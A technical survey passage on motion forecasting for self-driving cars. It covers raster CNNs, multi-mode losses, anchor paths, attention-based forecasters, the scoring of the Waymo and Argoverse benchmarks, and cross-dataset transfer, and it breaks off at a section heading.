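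A single picture doesn't show how fast vehicles are moving, so the program also draws each vehicle's boxes from the previous four time steps, 0.1 s apart, and makes the older ones darker. Djuric and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an older image network. Without the past boxes, the network's average error over three seconds was 3.14 m, more than twice that of a Kalman filter (1.46 m). Adding them reduced the error to 1.24 m. Giving the network the agent's speed, acceleration and turn rate as numbers instead reduced it to 0.97 m, and doing both reduced it to 0.86 m.

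*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) extended this system to predict several possible futures. Its picture has 300 by 300 pixels at 0.2 m per pixel, so it covers 60 by 60 m. *Improving Movement Predictions of Traffic Actors in Bird's-Eye View Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a later Uber system with the same picture size, which placed the agent so that the picture showed 50 m ahead, 10 m behind and 30 m to each side.

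With this layout, the junction 30 m ahead of the approaching car is 150 pixels above it in the picture. If the car goes straight on at 10 m/s, it leaves the top of the picture after five seconds, but the forecast runs for six, so the network has to predict the last 10 m without a map.

### From a picture to several paths

The picture consists of 270,000 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Cui and colleagues passed it through MobileNet-v2, an image network designed to run on phones. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels and all channels (the separate layers of numbers in an image) in one operation. MobileNet first applies a 3 by 3 grid of weights to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each pixel. With 64 channels in and 64 out, this takes 4,672 weights instead of 36,864.

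Some layers move the grid two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the picture. *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a faster variant that shrinks the picture to 10 by 10 cells with 640 numbers each, then averages over the cells.

Cui and colleagues' network joins its summary of the picture to the agent's speed, acceleration and turn rate, and later layers turn the combined list into a forecast. For M modes over H time steps, the forecast needs an x and a y for every step of every mode, plus one score per mode:

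number of outputs = (2H + 1) · M

With 60 steps and three modes, the network outputs 363 numbers. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p(m) that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that attention uses for its weights.

### The multiple-trajectory loss

Training needs a rule for correcting M predicted paths with one recorded path. Let L(m) be the ADE of mode m. An obvious candidate is the expected error, which Cui and colleagues call the mixture-of-experts loss:

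ME loss = Σ p(m) · L(m), summed over the modes m

This loss does not reward the network for making its modes differ. For a given picture, the network outputs the same paths and probabilities whichever future follows. Averaged over the possible futures, the loss is Σ p(m) · E[L(m)], where E[L(m)] is the expected error of mode m. A weighted average cannot be smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so the network minimizes the loss by finding the one path with the lowest expected error and putting all the probability on it. The other modes either copy that path or receive no probability. This failure is called mode collapse.

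Cui and colleagues' multiple-trajectory prediction (MTP) loss starts by picking a winner, the mode m* that lies closest to the recorded path:

m* = the m with the smallest dist(recorded path, path m)

MTP loss = −ln p(m*) + α · L(m*)

The number α, which Cui and colleagues set to 1, balances the two terms. Deo and Trivedi's loss for highway manoeuvres also has one term that trains the probabilities as a classifier and another that corrects only the path of m*. They use a label to pick m*, whereas Cui and colleagues pick it by distance. This kind of training is called winner-takes-all.

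As an example of both losses, suppose that 70% of the cars in the approaching car's position go straight and end at (60, 0), while 30% turn left and end at (35, 15). Counting only endpoints, suppose a network with two modes starts as follows.

| Mode | Starting endpoint | Distance to (60, 0) | Distance to (35, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 2) | 10.2 m | 19.8 m |
| B | (45, 10) | 18.0 m | 11.2 m |

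The MTP loss selects A whenever the car went straight and B whenever it turned. Training on the straight recordings moves A to (60, 0), and training on the others moves B to (35, 15). The average of the first term is −0.7 ln p(A) − 0.3 ln p(B), which is lowest at p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.3, so the network learns both paths and their correct probabilities.

Under the mixture-of-experts loss, each recording pulls both endpoints towards the same place. The pull is equally strong at any distance, so the 70% outweigh the 30%, and both modes move towards (60, 0). Probability also shifts to A because its expected error at the start is lower, at 13.1 m against 16.0 m for B. The final loss is about 8.7 m, and the forecast no longer contains the left turn.

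### What the Uber errors compare

Cui and colleagues trained and tested their network on 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, with 7.8 million examples of moving vehicles. Their main baseline was an unscented Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that can handle curved motion.

| Method | Modes | Error at 1 s (m) | Error at 6 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 1 | 0.54 | 10.58 |
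| CNN, single path | 1 | 0.34 | 4.14 |
| CNN, mixture-of-experts loss | 3 | 0.34 | 4.13 |
| CNN, MTP loss | 2 | 0.25 | 2.72 |
| CNN, MTP loss | 3 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| CNN, MTP loss | 4 | 0.24 | 2.51 |

The filter and the single-path network each had one guess, so the 61% drop in error at six seconds is a fair comparison. The further drop from 4.14 to 2.31 m is not a fair comparison, because a three-mode network could have up to three guesses. For networks with several modes, Cui and colleagues discarded the modes with a probability below 0.2 and counted the error of the best one left. They argued that scoring only the most likely mode favours single-path networks, which are good at producing unrealistic averages, and that their measure agreed better with what they saw in the vehicle. Both points are reasonable, but the 2.31 m still reflects extra guesses as well as better prediction. The mixture-of-experts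 network gained nothing from the same rule, because its modes had collapsed into the same guess.

Most of the extra modes probably covered different speeds. About 95% of the test vehicles went roughly straight. Going from one mode to three reduced the error along the direction of travel from 3.91 to 2.05 m, but the sideways error only from 0.72 to 0.46 m. With four modes, the straight path split into a fast and a slow version. Turns remained much harder to predict. At six seconds, the error was 4.18 m for left turns and 5.42 m for right turns, compared with 2.18 m for driving straight.

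*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) tested Uber's design on nuScenes. When only the path ranked most likely was scored, the average error over six seconds was 4.17 m with one mode and 4.13 m with three. When the most accurate of the three paths was scored, the error was 2.93 m. The three-mode network was therefore hardly better at picking the right path, and a planner benefits from it only by considering several paths at once.

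Picking the winner by distance can also give the wrong mode. If a car goes straight on but brakes and ends at (30, 0), the turning mode at (35, 15) is 15.8 m away and the straight mode at (60, 0) is 30 m away, so the turning mode wins and training bends its path towards the straight road. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried picking the winner by the angle of its endpoint as seen from the agent, which is 0° for the straight mode and 23° for the turning one. They concluded that this improves the prediction of turns, and with three modes it did, lowering the error for right turns from 5.42 to 5.17 m. With two and with four modes, however, the errors for turns rose.

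The probabilities matched the test data well. For instance, modes with a predicted probability of 30% were the closest to the car's actual path about 30% of the time. But this is the probability that a path is the closest of the M paths, not the probability that the car will follow it. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) likewise argues that a model trained with winner-takes-all no longer fits a full probability distribution. The method is still common. For example, *Recall to Predict* (2026), which retrieves typical motions from a stored bank, also corrects only the closest mode.

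### Anchor paths and trajectory sets

Winner-takes-all training can also fail. If a predicted path is far from every recorded path when training begins, it is never the closest, so the loss never corrects it. If B in the example had started at (10, 40), A would have been closest every time, and the network would again have predicted only the straight path.

*MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), which describes a forecaster developed at Waymo, reports a test on a simulated junction where cars took three routes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A network with five unconstrained paths ended up using only one or two of them, and the result depended heavily on its starting weights.

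MultiPath instead fixes a set of typical paths, called anchors, before training. The k-means algorithm sorts the recorded paths into K groups of similar ones, and the average path of each group becomes an anchor. For each anchor k, the network outputs a probability p(k) and, at every time step t, an offset μ(k, t) and a spread C(k, t). The predicted position is a bell curve N centred on the anchor position a(k, t) plus the offset. With k* as the anchor closest to the recorded path s, the loss is

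−ln p(k*) − Σ ln N(s(t); a(k*, t) + μ(k*, t), C(k*, t)), summed over t

This is winner-takes-all training in which each example keeps the same winner throughout, because the anchors do not move. In the simulated junction, MultiPath recovered all three routes. On about 200 hours of driving in North American cities, its average error over six seconds was 0.58 m for the best of five paths, against 0.87 m for a network that predicted paths without anchors. Its most likely path had an error of 1.17 m, the same as a network that output one path.

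Anchors also build local traffic habits into the network. Chai and colleagues note that the left and right turns among their anchors have different shapes and that most U-turns go left, because the data come from North America. In countries that drive on the left, the offsets would have to correct for this. Most anchors also fit any given scene badly, which *MultiPath++* (2021) gives as the reason for replacing them with anchors that the network learns during training.

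CoverNet chooses from a fixed list of paths and predicts no offsets, which makes forecasting a pure classification problem. To build the list, Phan-Minh and colleagues took 20,000 recorded paths and set a tolerance ε. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the path that lies within ε of the most paths not yet covered, until it has covered them all. On nuScenes, a tolerance of 8 m needed 64 paths and one of 2 m needed 2,206. Modes cannot collapse because the paths never change, but coverage within ε is guaranteed only for motion like that in the sample.

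A second version builds its list from the agent's current speed v. It combines constant forward and sideways accelerations, and uses a simple model of a car to compute the path for each combination. A sideways acceleration a produces a curve of radius v²/a, so 2 m/s² gives a radius of 50 m at 10 m/s and 12.5 m at 5 m/s. The car could physically follow every path on the list.

The table shows Phan-Minh and colleagues' results on nuScenes. The hit rate is the share of agents for which one of the five most likely predicted paths stayed within 2 m of the true path for all six seconds.

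| Method | Paths | Average error, likeliest path (m) | Average error, best of five (m) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 9% |
| CNN, single path | 1 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 5% |
| CNN, MTP loss | 3 | 4.13 | 2.93 | 10% |
| MultiPath | 64 | 5.05 | 2.32 | 10% |
| CoverNet, fixed list | 232 | 4.73 | 2.14 | 15% |
| CoverNet, fixed and speed-based lists | 774 | 3.87 | 1.96 | 33% |

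MultiPath's most likely path was less accurate than a constant-velocity prediction, and the single-path network was only 10% better than constant velocity, probably because the training set was small, at about 32,000 examples. On the researchers' own recordings from Singapore, with a million training examples, constant velocity had an error of 3.63 m, compared with 2.30 m for MultiPath and 1.88 m for the single-path network. Image networks have to learn from examples what the colours mean and how cars move, so with a small dataset they can lose most of their advantage even when tested on the dataset they were trained on.

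### Networks that combine a CNN and LSTMs

Fading boxes show motion indirectly, though the tracker already supplies it as numbers, so several designs use a CNN for the map and LSTMs for the tracks. Djuric and colleagues took a first step toward this by adding an LSTM decoder, which reduced their average error over three seconds from 0.71 to 0.62 m, the lowest of their versions.

*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) encodes the agent's track with one LSTM and its neighbours with others, one for each pair of agent types, such as pedestrian and bus. A four-layer CNN processes a local map, rotated to match the agent's heading. The network joins the three results into one vector, which a recurrent decoder turns into accelerations and steering rates. A simple model of a car then converts these into positions, so the network can't predict that a car will slide sideways.

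The map mainly reduced the number of impossible paths. In a test on pedestrians near buildings, adding it cut the share of sampled paths that ran into an obstacle from 4.6% to 1.0%. On nuScenes, predicted paths crossed the road boundary less often with the map, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, Wang, Cui and colleagues point out that networks using rasters can still predict paths that leave the road, since nothing constrains their output.

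Pathiraja, Munasinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Aware Attention for Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, measured how much each input helps on nuScenes. Their network processes the map with ResNet-50, an image network, and each track with two stacked LSTM layers. They trained it with the MTP loss after another loss led to mode collapse. With only the agent's own track, the average error for the best of five paths was 2.22 m. Adding the map reduced it to 1.90 m. Adding information about neighbours instead did not help (2.28 m), but adding both reduced the error to 1.73 m. On highways, by contrast, information about neighbours gave Deo and Trivedi's network most of its advantage without any map.

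Their full network led the nuScenes leaderboard among methods that used rasters, with an error of 1.67 m. The error can also depend heavily on the implementation. MultiPath's error was 1.78 m on the leaderboard, but Phan-Minh and colleagues had measured 2.32 m with their own version of it.

### What a raster costs

Finer pixels show more detail but require more computation, because halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels. In *VectorNet*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared pictures that covered the same area at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 m per pixel. The finest pictures required 16 times as many operations as the coarsest. They reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.82 to 0.72 m on the team's own data, but only from 2.21 to 2.16 m on the first Argoverse dataset.

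Smaller pixels also reduce the area that a 3 by 3 grid of weights covers in each layer, so distant parts of the road have less influence on the forecast. Collecting features along the agent's whole past path, instead of only at its current position, reduced the Argoverse error from 2.16 to 1.96 m.

The Uber systems draw a new picture for every agent, so computation grows with the number of agents. For 32 agents, a slimmed-down MobileNet-v2 took 21 ms on a graphics card, and Chou and colleagues' faster design took 10 ms. MultiPath avoids this by drawing one picture of the whole scene, running the large network once, and cutting out a small patch of the result for each agent.

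However, a shared picture cannot be aligned with every agent's heading. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that pictures aligned with the automated vehicle rotate whenever that vehicle turns. MultiPath therefore rotates each patch to match its agent's heading. Chou and colleagues trained a separate network for each version of the picture and measured its average error over six seconds. They found that rotating the picture to match the agent's heading affected this error more than any other drawing choice they tried.

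| Picture | Cyclists (m) | Pedestrians (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 0.2 m pixels, agent facing up | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 m pixels | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 m pixels | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| North facing up | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| No traffic lights | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| No lane directions | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Colours learned by the network | 1.05 | 0.53 |

### One drawing convention per network

Apart from the rotation, none of these choices made much difference. But each network in the table was tested on the style it was trained on, so the results show that many conventions work but don't measure how well a network trained on one would work on another. The published systems differ in almost every respect.

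| System | Pixels | Area covered | One picture per | Past positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djuric and colleagues | 300 × 300 | 30 × 30 m | Agent | Boxes that darken with age |
| Cui and colleagues | 300 × 300 | 60 × 60 m | Agent | Boxes that darken with age |
| CoverNet | 500 × 500 | 50 × 50 m | Agent | Boxes that lose colour with age |
| MultiPath | 400 × 400 | 80 × 80 m | Scene | A separate channel for each time step |
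| Gao and colleagues' CNN | 400 × 400 | 100 × 100 m or 130 × 130 m | Scene | A full picture for each time step |

A CNN has no information about scale except what it learned from its training pictures. A stop line 20 m ahead is 100 pixels away at 0.2 m per pixel and 200 pixels away at 0.1 m per pixel. A network trained at 0.2 m per pixel would therefore place the line 40 m ahead in a picture drawn at 0.1 m per pixel. Differences in sampling rate cause the same problem. For a car moving at 10 m/s, boxes drawn ten times a second are 1 m apart, while boxes drawn from nuScenes, which has two labels a second, are 5 m apart. A network trained on ten boxes a second would treat the 5 m spacing as a speed of 50 m/s, even if the correct speed is supplied as a number.

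Engineers can redraw a new dataset in the style of the training data, but only with the information its map contains. If the map omits traffic lights or crosswalks, a network trained on complete maps may predict motion as if the junction had none. The small loss in the row without traffic lights does not apply here, because the network in that row was trained without them.

Drawing the map in a consistent style does not guarantee that a network will transfer. Chou and colleagues trained a network on vehicles and tested it on cyclists and pedestrians from the same recordings. Its average error was 3.11 m for cyclists and 1.96 m for pedestrians, worse than the Kalman filter's 2.89 and 0.67 m. Further training on cyclists reduced the cyclist error to 1.05 m, slightly better than training from scratch. For pedestrians, training on vehicles first gave a larger error than training from scratch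 (0.59 against 0.52 m).

To check how closely a trained network follows the drawn road, Djuric and colleagues slid a small black square across the picture and recorded how much the forecast changed. For a car turning right, it changed most when the square hid nearby vehicles and the crosswalks in the turning lane. Researchers later used a more complex test, bending the road in the input.

According to *BEVTraj* (2025), drawing the map as a raster image can also blur the direction of lanes and the connections between them, so a CNN must recover both from pixels. Gao and colleagues instead gave their network the map's own points and lines, called a vector map. Their network used 0.04 billion operations per agent, compared with 10.6 billion for their best CNN, which took a picture of the scene as input.

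## Benchmark tests and the move to attention models

Uber's researchers tested their image networks on private recordings, so outsiders could not test other designs on the same data. Public competitions solve this problem by scoring every entry on the same recordings with the same formula.

### How the competitions work

The organiser publishes complete recordings for training and validation, but only the first part of each recording for the test set. Teams upload their predicted paths, and the organiser's server compares them with the actual paths, which the organiser keeps private.

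Waymo's *Motion Prediction* describes a competition in which each test scene contains a map, one second of tracks and a list of up to eight agents to predict. Each predicted path consists of 16 positions, two for each of the next eight seconds, and has a confidence score. A team can submit three times every 30 days. Without such a limit, a team could upload hundreds of variants and keep the one that scored best by chance.

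The Waymo and Argoverse 2 benchmarks each rank entries by a single number. Waymo uses soft mAP, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds and over agent types, so cyclists count as much as cars. Argoverse 2 uses Brier-minFDE for a single agent per scene.

Both competitions have wound down. Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026 but keeps its leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The latest winners in Argoverse's *Prior Competitions* date from 2023. Argoverse has also released the previously hidden future trajectories of its test set. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) report in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* that they downloaded them on October 26, 2026. Since anyone can now train on these trajectories, new Argoverse 2 scores deserve less trust than older ones.

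### Why learned models win

The release let Gadzhiev and Morochko test a constant-velocity model and a small LSTM on all 24,984 test scenes, the same ones the leaderboard uses. The table adds QCNet, an attention network from 2023, with its leaderboard scores from *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026). Each method is allowed only one guess.

| Method | Input | ADE (m) | FDE at 6 s (m) |
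|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | The agent's last two positions | 4.40 | 11.62 |
| LSTM | The agent's own track | 3.11 | 8.25 |
| QCNet | All tracks and the map | 1.69 | 4.30 |

Learning from the agent's track alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement at six seconds. The rest comes from QCNet's additional inputs, its larger size and its training set, which had about four times as many scenes. The table doesn't show how much each of these contributed, but the WOMD and nuScenes results suggest that a map helps a great deal once a network has enough examples to learn how drivers use the road.

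The networks' advantage over simple motion models grows with the forecast horizon. QCNet's error is 2.7 m lower than the constant-velocity model's on average over six seconds, and 7.3 m lower at the end. The Uber networks' advantage over the Kalman filter grew in the same way. A car can't change its speed or direction much in one second, so a straight line is a good short forecast. Over six seconds the driver has time to brake or turn, and the road and other agents influence which the driver does.

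Hand-built models are still more accurate in some cases. A constant-velocity model predicted pedestrians' motion more accurately than the LSTM did. For vehicles, the LSTM's average error on validation scenes was 12.3 m when its only inputs were positions, against 4.3 m for constant velocity. The LSTM became more accurate than constant velocity after Gadzhiev and Morochko added the displacement between successive positions as an input. The constant-velocity score also depends on the implementation. Wilson and colleagues had reported a final error of 17.44 m for it on Argoverse 2, about 50% higher than Gadzhiev and Morochko's figure.

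Industry has moved in the same direction. Apollo, an open-source driving platform, used to have separate predictors for agents moving freely, vehicles following one lane and vehicles following a sequence of lanes. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that versions 6 and 7 added a model for interacting vehicles and a pedestrian model that uses a semantic map.

### Why vector maps and attention replaced images and recurrence

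Around 2020, researchers began to replace the map drawn as an image with its original points and lines, as Gao and colleagues did in VectorNet. Drawing the map as an image rounds every position to a pixel, and most of the computation is then done on empty areas. Datasets already supplied the detail needed for the change. The vector maps described in Argoverse's *Overview* include lane boundaries and their marking types, traffic directions, crosswalks and junctions. Such details help to predict behaviour. For example, drivers change lanes more often where the boundary is dashed.

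An LSTM processes time steps in order, so a graphics processor can't compute them in parallel. If the LSTM also predicts the future one step at a time, its errors accumulate, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence*. Attention processes all time steps in parallel. The same operation can also relate an agent to its own past, its neighbours and the lanes, so it replaces several separate components.

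The move to attention models took a few years. LaneGCN, from 2020, applied convolutions to a graph of connected lanes. TNT and DenseTNT chose among possible endpoints, then filled in the path to each. Later networks such as MTR, Wayformer and QCNet used attention for nearly everything.

Zhou and colleagues' attention network won Waymo's 2025 challenge in joint forecasting with a soft mAP of 0.30 and a minFDE of 1.69 m. Waymo's LSTM baseline had a soft mAP of 0.07 and a minFDE of 5.03 m. The baseline was not meant to compete, so the gap reflects years of work on training and network size as well as the change to attention.

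### An attention forecaster, step by step

The main parts of the forecaster in *Recall to Predict* are typical of current designs. For example, it might have to predict the motion of the car approaching the junction at 10 m/s.

The first step is to represent the scene as polylines, which are chains of short line segments. The origin is at the car, and the x-axis points along its heading. The left-turn lane might be the points (30, 0), (33, 2), (35, 6) and (35, 15), each with attributes such as direction. A track is also a polyline, with one point per time step. The network takes the tracks of the car and 32 neighbours, 256 map polylines and the nearest traffic light.

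Next, the network turns each polyline into a list of 128 numbers, called a token. A small network processes each point separately with the same weights, and a pooling step keeps the largest value of each feature across the points. Pooling loses some information about where the polyline lies, so the network adds an encoding of its position and direction to the token. The scene is now about 290 tokens, or 37,000 numbers, compared with 270,000 for one of Uber's pictures.

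Attention then relates the tokens in three stages. The agents' tokens attend to each other, which can capture yielding or car-following. Separately, the lane and traffic-light tokens attend to each other. Finally, all tokens attend to all others. After these stages, the car's token also contains information about, for example, a red light over its lane or a pedestrian at the crosswalk.

The decoder produces the modes from six queries, each a list of 128 numbers that the network learns in training and turns into one predicted path. In many designs, each query starts out the same for every scene. *Recall to Predict* first adapts the queries to the car's track and its neighbours, then uses each one to select a path from a bank of 4,096 typical motions. Each path has a stored code, and the network selects the path whose code is closest to the query. This hard choice provides no gradient for training,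 so the training step substitutes a smooth, weighted choice when it adjusts the network's weights.

The six queries then pass through several decoder layers. In each layer, a query takes in the car's token and attends to the tokens for the lanes and the light. A query that began with a gentle left turn might put most of its attention weight on the left-turn lane and shift its path to fit that lane's curve. After the last layer, small networks convert each query into a confidence score and a full path with a spread at each time step.

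Training is winner-takes-all, with an extra penalty that stops the queries from all selecting the same motion:

penalty = λ · Σ cos(q_i, q_j)², summed over all pairs of different queries i and j

The cosine is 1 for queries that point in the same direction and 0 for queries at right angles, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the Argoverse 2 test set, this network had a minFDE of 1.33 m and a Brier-minFDE of 2.03. The difference of 0.70 is about what six equal probabilities would give (0.69), so its confidence scores were almost no more useful than equal probabilities. The bank consists mostly of vehicle motions and represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely.

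Other networks differ mainly in their coordinates and queries. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) reports that QCNet describes the scene in each agent's own coordinate frame and treats every agent as a prediction target in training. QCNet has about 7.6 million weights, four times as many as Forecast-MAE, another attention network. MTR and Wayformer start with 64 queries and reduce the resulting paths to six. Zhou and colleagues' ModeSeq orders its modes so that each one attends to the earlier ones and can cover futures they left out.

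### Motion tokens

A second family of forecasters works like language models, which predict a sentence one word at a time from a fixed vocabulary. MotionLM predicts small movements in the same way. If each step has 13 possible forward values and 13 possible sideways values, the vocabulary has 169 motion tokens. At each time step the network gives every token a probability, samples one, moves the agent by that amount, and uses the result as input for the next step.

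Repeating the procedure gives as many possible futures as desired. If the network draws tokens for several agents at each step, the agents can also react to one another within a single future. For example, if one car starts to brake in the first second, the car behind it can brake in response in the next. However, errors accumulate, as they do in an LSTM that predicts each step from its own earlier predictions.

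Benchmarks accept only six paths, so these models group their samples into six clusters and submit the centres. Clustering suits distance measures better than soft mAP. On Waymo's test set, DriveGPT, a model of this kind, had a minFDE of 1.06 m, better than most competitors, but a soft mAP of only 0.38. *MoCAR* (2026) describes motion with codes of 24 numbers and rebuilds the connections to nearby lanes and agents around each newly predicted position.

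### Leaderboard scores up to late 2026

Progress on Argoverse 2 has slowed. The table combines BANet's December 2022 score with scores from Zhou and colleagues and *Recall to Predict*. The last column is Brier-minFDE minus minFDE, the average penalty for low confidence in the best mode.

| Entry | Date of score | minFDE (m) | Brier-minFDE | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANet | December 2022 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 0.56 |
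| QCNet | 2023 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| DeMo | 2024 | 1.17 | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| ModeSeq | May 2026 | 1.26 | 1.87 | 0.61 |

From BANet to DeMo, minFDE fell by 14% but the ranking measure fell by only 4%, because the penalty grew almost to what it would be if all six paths had equal probabilities. Networks became better at placing one of their six paths near the truth, but worse at indicating which one. This could be partly because paths that lie closer together have to share the probability. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (July 2026), Knoche, de Geus and Leibe named DONUT, another attention network, as state of the art on Argoverse 2.

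A July 2026 comparison on Waymo's test set excluded methods that use extra training data or lidar (laser scans). The researchers' own version of DONUT had the highest soft mAP of the methods compared. It also beat the best 2024 entry that used lidar.

| Entry | Date of score | Soft mAP | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModeSeq, one network | 2024 | 0.449 | 1.08 |
| ModeSeq, several networks combined | 2024 | 0.474 | 1.18 |
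| MTR v3, several networks and lidar | 2024 | 0.497 | 1.11 |
| DONUT-NLL, six paths chosen for soft mAP | July 2026 | 0.502 | 1.33 |
| DONUT-NLL, six paths chosen for minFDE | July 2026 | 0.165 | 1.03 |

The last two rows show results from the same trained network. Knoche and colleagues trained it to predict a probability distribution, drew samples from it, and used two rules to choose six paths. For minFDE, they adjusted six endpoints to minimize the average distance from a sample to the nearest endpoint. For soft mAP, they repeatedly picked the endpoint that would count as a hit for the most samples not already covered by an earlier pick.

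Suppose again that a car will end up between 40 and 70 m ahead, or perhaps turn left, and that a network has six guesses. Guesses at 45, 55 and 65 m are within 5 m of every position on the straight road. If a guess within 5 m counts as a hit, more guesses there can't add hits, so the other three are better placed on the left turn. But placing all six on the straight road would halve the average distance to the nearest guess there, from 2.5 to 1.25 m. Minimising distance therefore favours concentrating guesses on the most likely manoeuvre, while soft mAP favours spreading them out. A network's rank on either leaderboard depends partly on how its designers selected the six paths.

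For joint forecasts, *IMR* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.06 over QCNeXt, the previous best, on Argoverse 2's multi-agent measure.

### What the scores leave out

Best-of-six scoring ignores most of the forecast. If one mode is accurate and the other five run through buildings, minFDE is as good as if all six were plausible. The Brier penalty depends only on the probability of the best mode, so it doesn't reflect whether the other modes are plausible either. Waymo does measure how often predicted paths overlap with other agents, but only for each agent's most confident path, and this doesn't affect the ranking. A planner has to take the other modes into account, so an implausible one might make it brake for a car that isn't going to pull out.

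The probabilities are unreliable partly because winner-takes-all training often splits one manoeuvre among many candidate paths. Suppose 14 of a network's paths go straight, with a probability of 5% each, and five turn left, with 6% each. Going straight has a total probability of 70%, yet the five most probable paths all turn left. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, measured the effect on nuScenes with a Wayformer network that predicted 64 paths. Keeping the five most probable paths gave a minFDE of 8.29 m, while merging nearby paths into five clusters gave 3.05 m. A network trained to output five paths directly did about as well, at 2.98 m.

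An average score can hide large errors on rare cases. Of the Argoverse 2 test agents, 74% go roughly straight, 13% make a clear turn, and fewer than 2% are cyclists or motorcyclists. If a network had an average error of 1.2 m and its error for these riders doubled, its overall score would rise by only 0.02 m, less than the gap between ModeSeq and DeMo. Buses are also harder to predict than the average agent. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) tested three published networks, one of which scored 1.51 for buses and 1.32 overall on a version of Brier-minFDE that uses the average error. Waymo limits this problem by weighting agent types and path shapes equally, but a few U-turns can then noticeably change a network's score.

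*SHARP* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks also divide each scenario into history and future at one fixed point, whereas a vehicle must keep updating its forecasts, including for agents that have only just appeared. Benchmark tracks are also cleaner than a vehicle's own. The *AV2 2024 Unified Detection, Tracking, and Forecasting Challenge Announcement* explains that Argoverse's motion forecasting challenge supplies correct tracks. In the unified challenge, which Argoverse held separately in 2024, entrants had to detect and track agents from sensor data before forecasting their motion. The announcement also says that driving benchmarks have neglected rare types of object.

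The organisers favoured difficult scenes, which separate the entries better than ordinary traffic would. Argoverse designed its scenarios to contain as many interactions relevant to the recording vehicle as possible, according to Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, and Waymo selects agents for interesting behaviour and a balance of types. Because of this selection, a benchmark score is not an estimate of the average error on the road.

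Yao and colleagues point out that the leaderboards are still in-distribution tests, even though the future trajectories are hidden. A network can score higher by learning the peculiarities of a dataset, such as the layout of particular junctions.

A competition can avoid this by separating the data by place. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* describes one that took its training data from Moscow and excluded rain and snow. Part of the final test data also came from Moscow, but the rest came from Innopolis, Russia, and Ann Arbor in the United States, and included rain or snow. Entrants could tune their networks on labelled examples from three other places, which let them prepare for a change of city without data from Innopolis or Ann Arbor.

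## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The Yandex competition tested models in new cities, but within one dataset. A harder test uses scenes that another organisation recorded with different cars, sensors, labelling software and maps. Researchers usually run this test with several datasets and put the errors in a matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The cell in row A and column B holds E(A, B). The diagonal cells are in-distribution tests and the others are transfers, so three datasets give six transfers.

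The transfer loss is the difference between a cell and the diagonal cell in the same column. For example, Feng and colleagues trained MTR on WOMD and tested it on nuScenes, where its Brier-minFDE was 3.10. That is 8% above the 2.86 of an MTR network trained on nuScenes. Comparing along the row instead would give an increase of 46%, because the network trained on WOMD scored 2.13 on WOMD.

### Putting the datasets into one format

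Training on one dataset and testing on another requires both to have the same prediction task. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2024) argue in *Improving Transferability for Cross-Domain Trajectory Prediction via Neural Stochastic Differential Equation* that differences in observed history length, prediction horizon and sampling rate severely limit transfer.

Feng and colleagues converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD to a common format. They cut every recording to eight seconds at ten positions a second, and moved the origin of each scene to the agent being predicted. WOMD includes heights and the size of each vehicle, but nuScenes does not, so they kept only what all three have: position on the ground, velocity and heading. They then added acceleration and the type of agent. Map points are about 1 m apart in nuScenes and 0.2 to 2 m apart in Argoverse 2, so they interpolated the points to a spacing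 of 0.5 m.

Yao and colleagues, who compared only Argoverse 2 and WOMD, made different choices.

| | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 s | 5 s |
| Horizon | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Map | Lane centres, road lines, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs within 100 m | Lane segments and crosswalks |
| Agents predicted | Vehicles that the dataset marks for prediction | One marked agent per scene |

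Yao and colleagues dropped lane boundaries because WOMD lacks them inside junctions. A common format can include only what every dataset contains, and a network may lose some accuracy without the rest. It also loses that accuracy when tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so the transfer loss remains a fair comparison.

Conversion cannot remove errors in the tracks. Park and colleagues found that positions in nuScenes tend to be off sideways and those in WOMD lengthwise, while the tracker in the first Argoverse dataset sometimes confuses one vehicle with another. Conversion can also add differences between datasets. People labelled nuScenes only twice a second, so when a track is converted to ten positions a second, four out of five positions are not hand-labelled and presumably come from interpolation.

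### The first matrices

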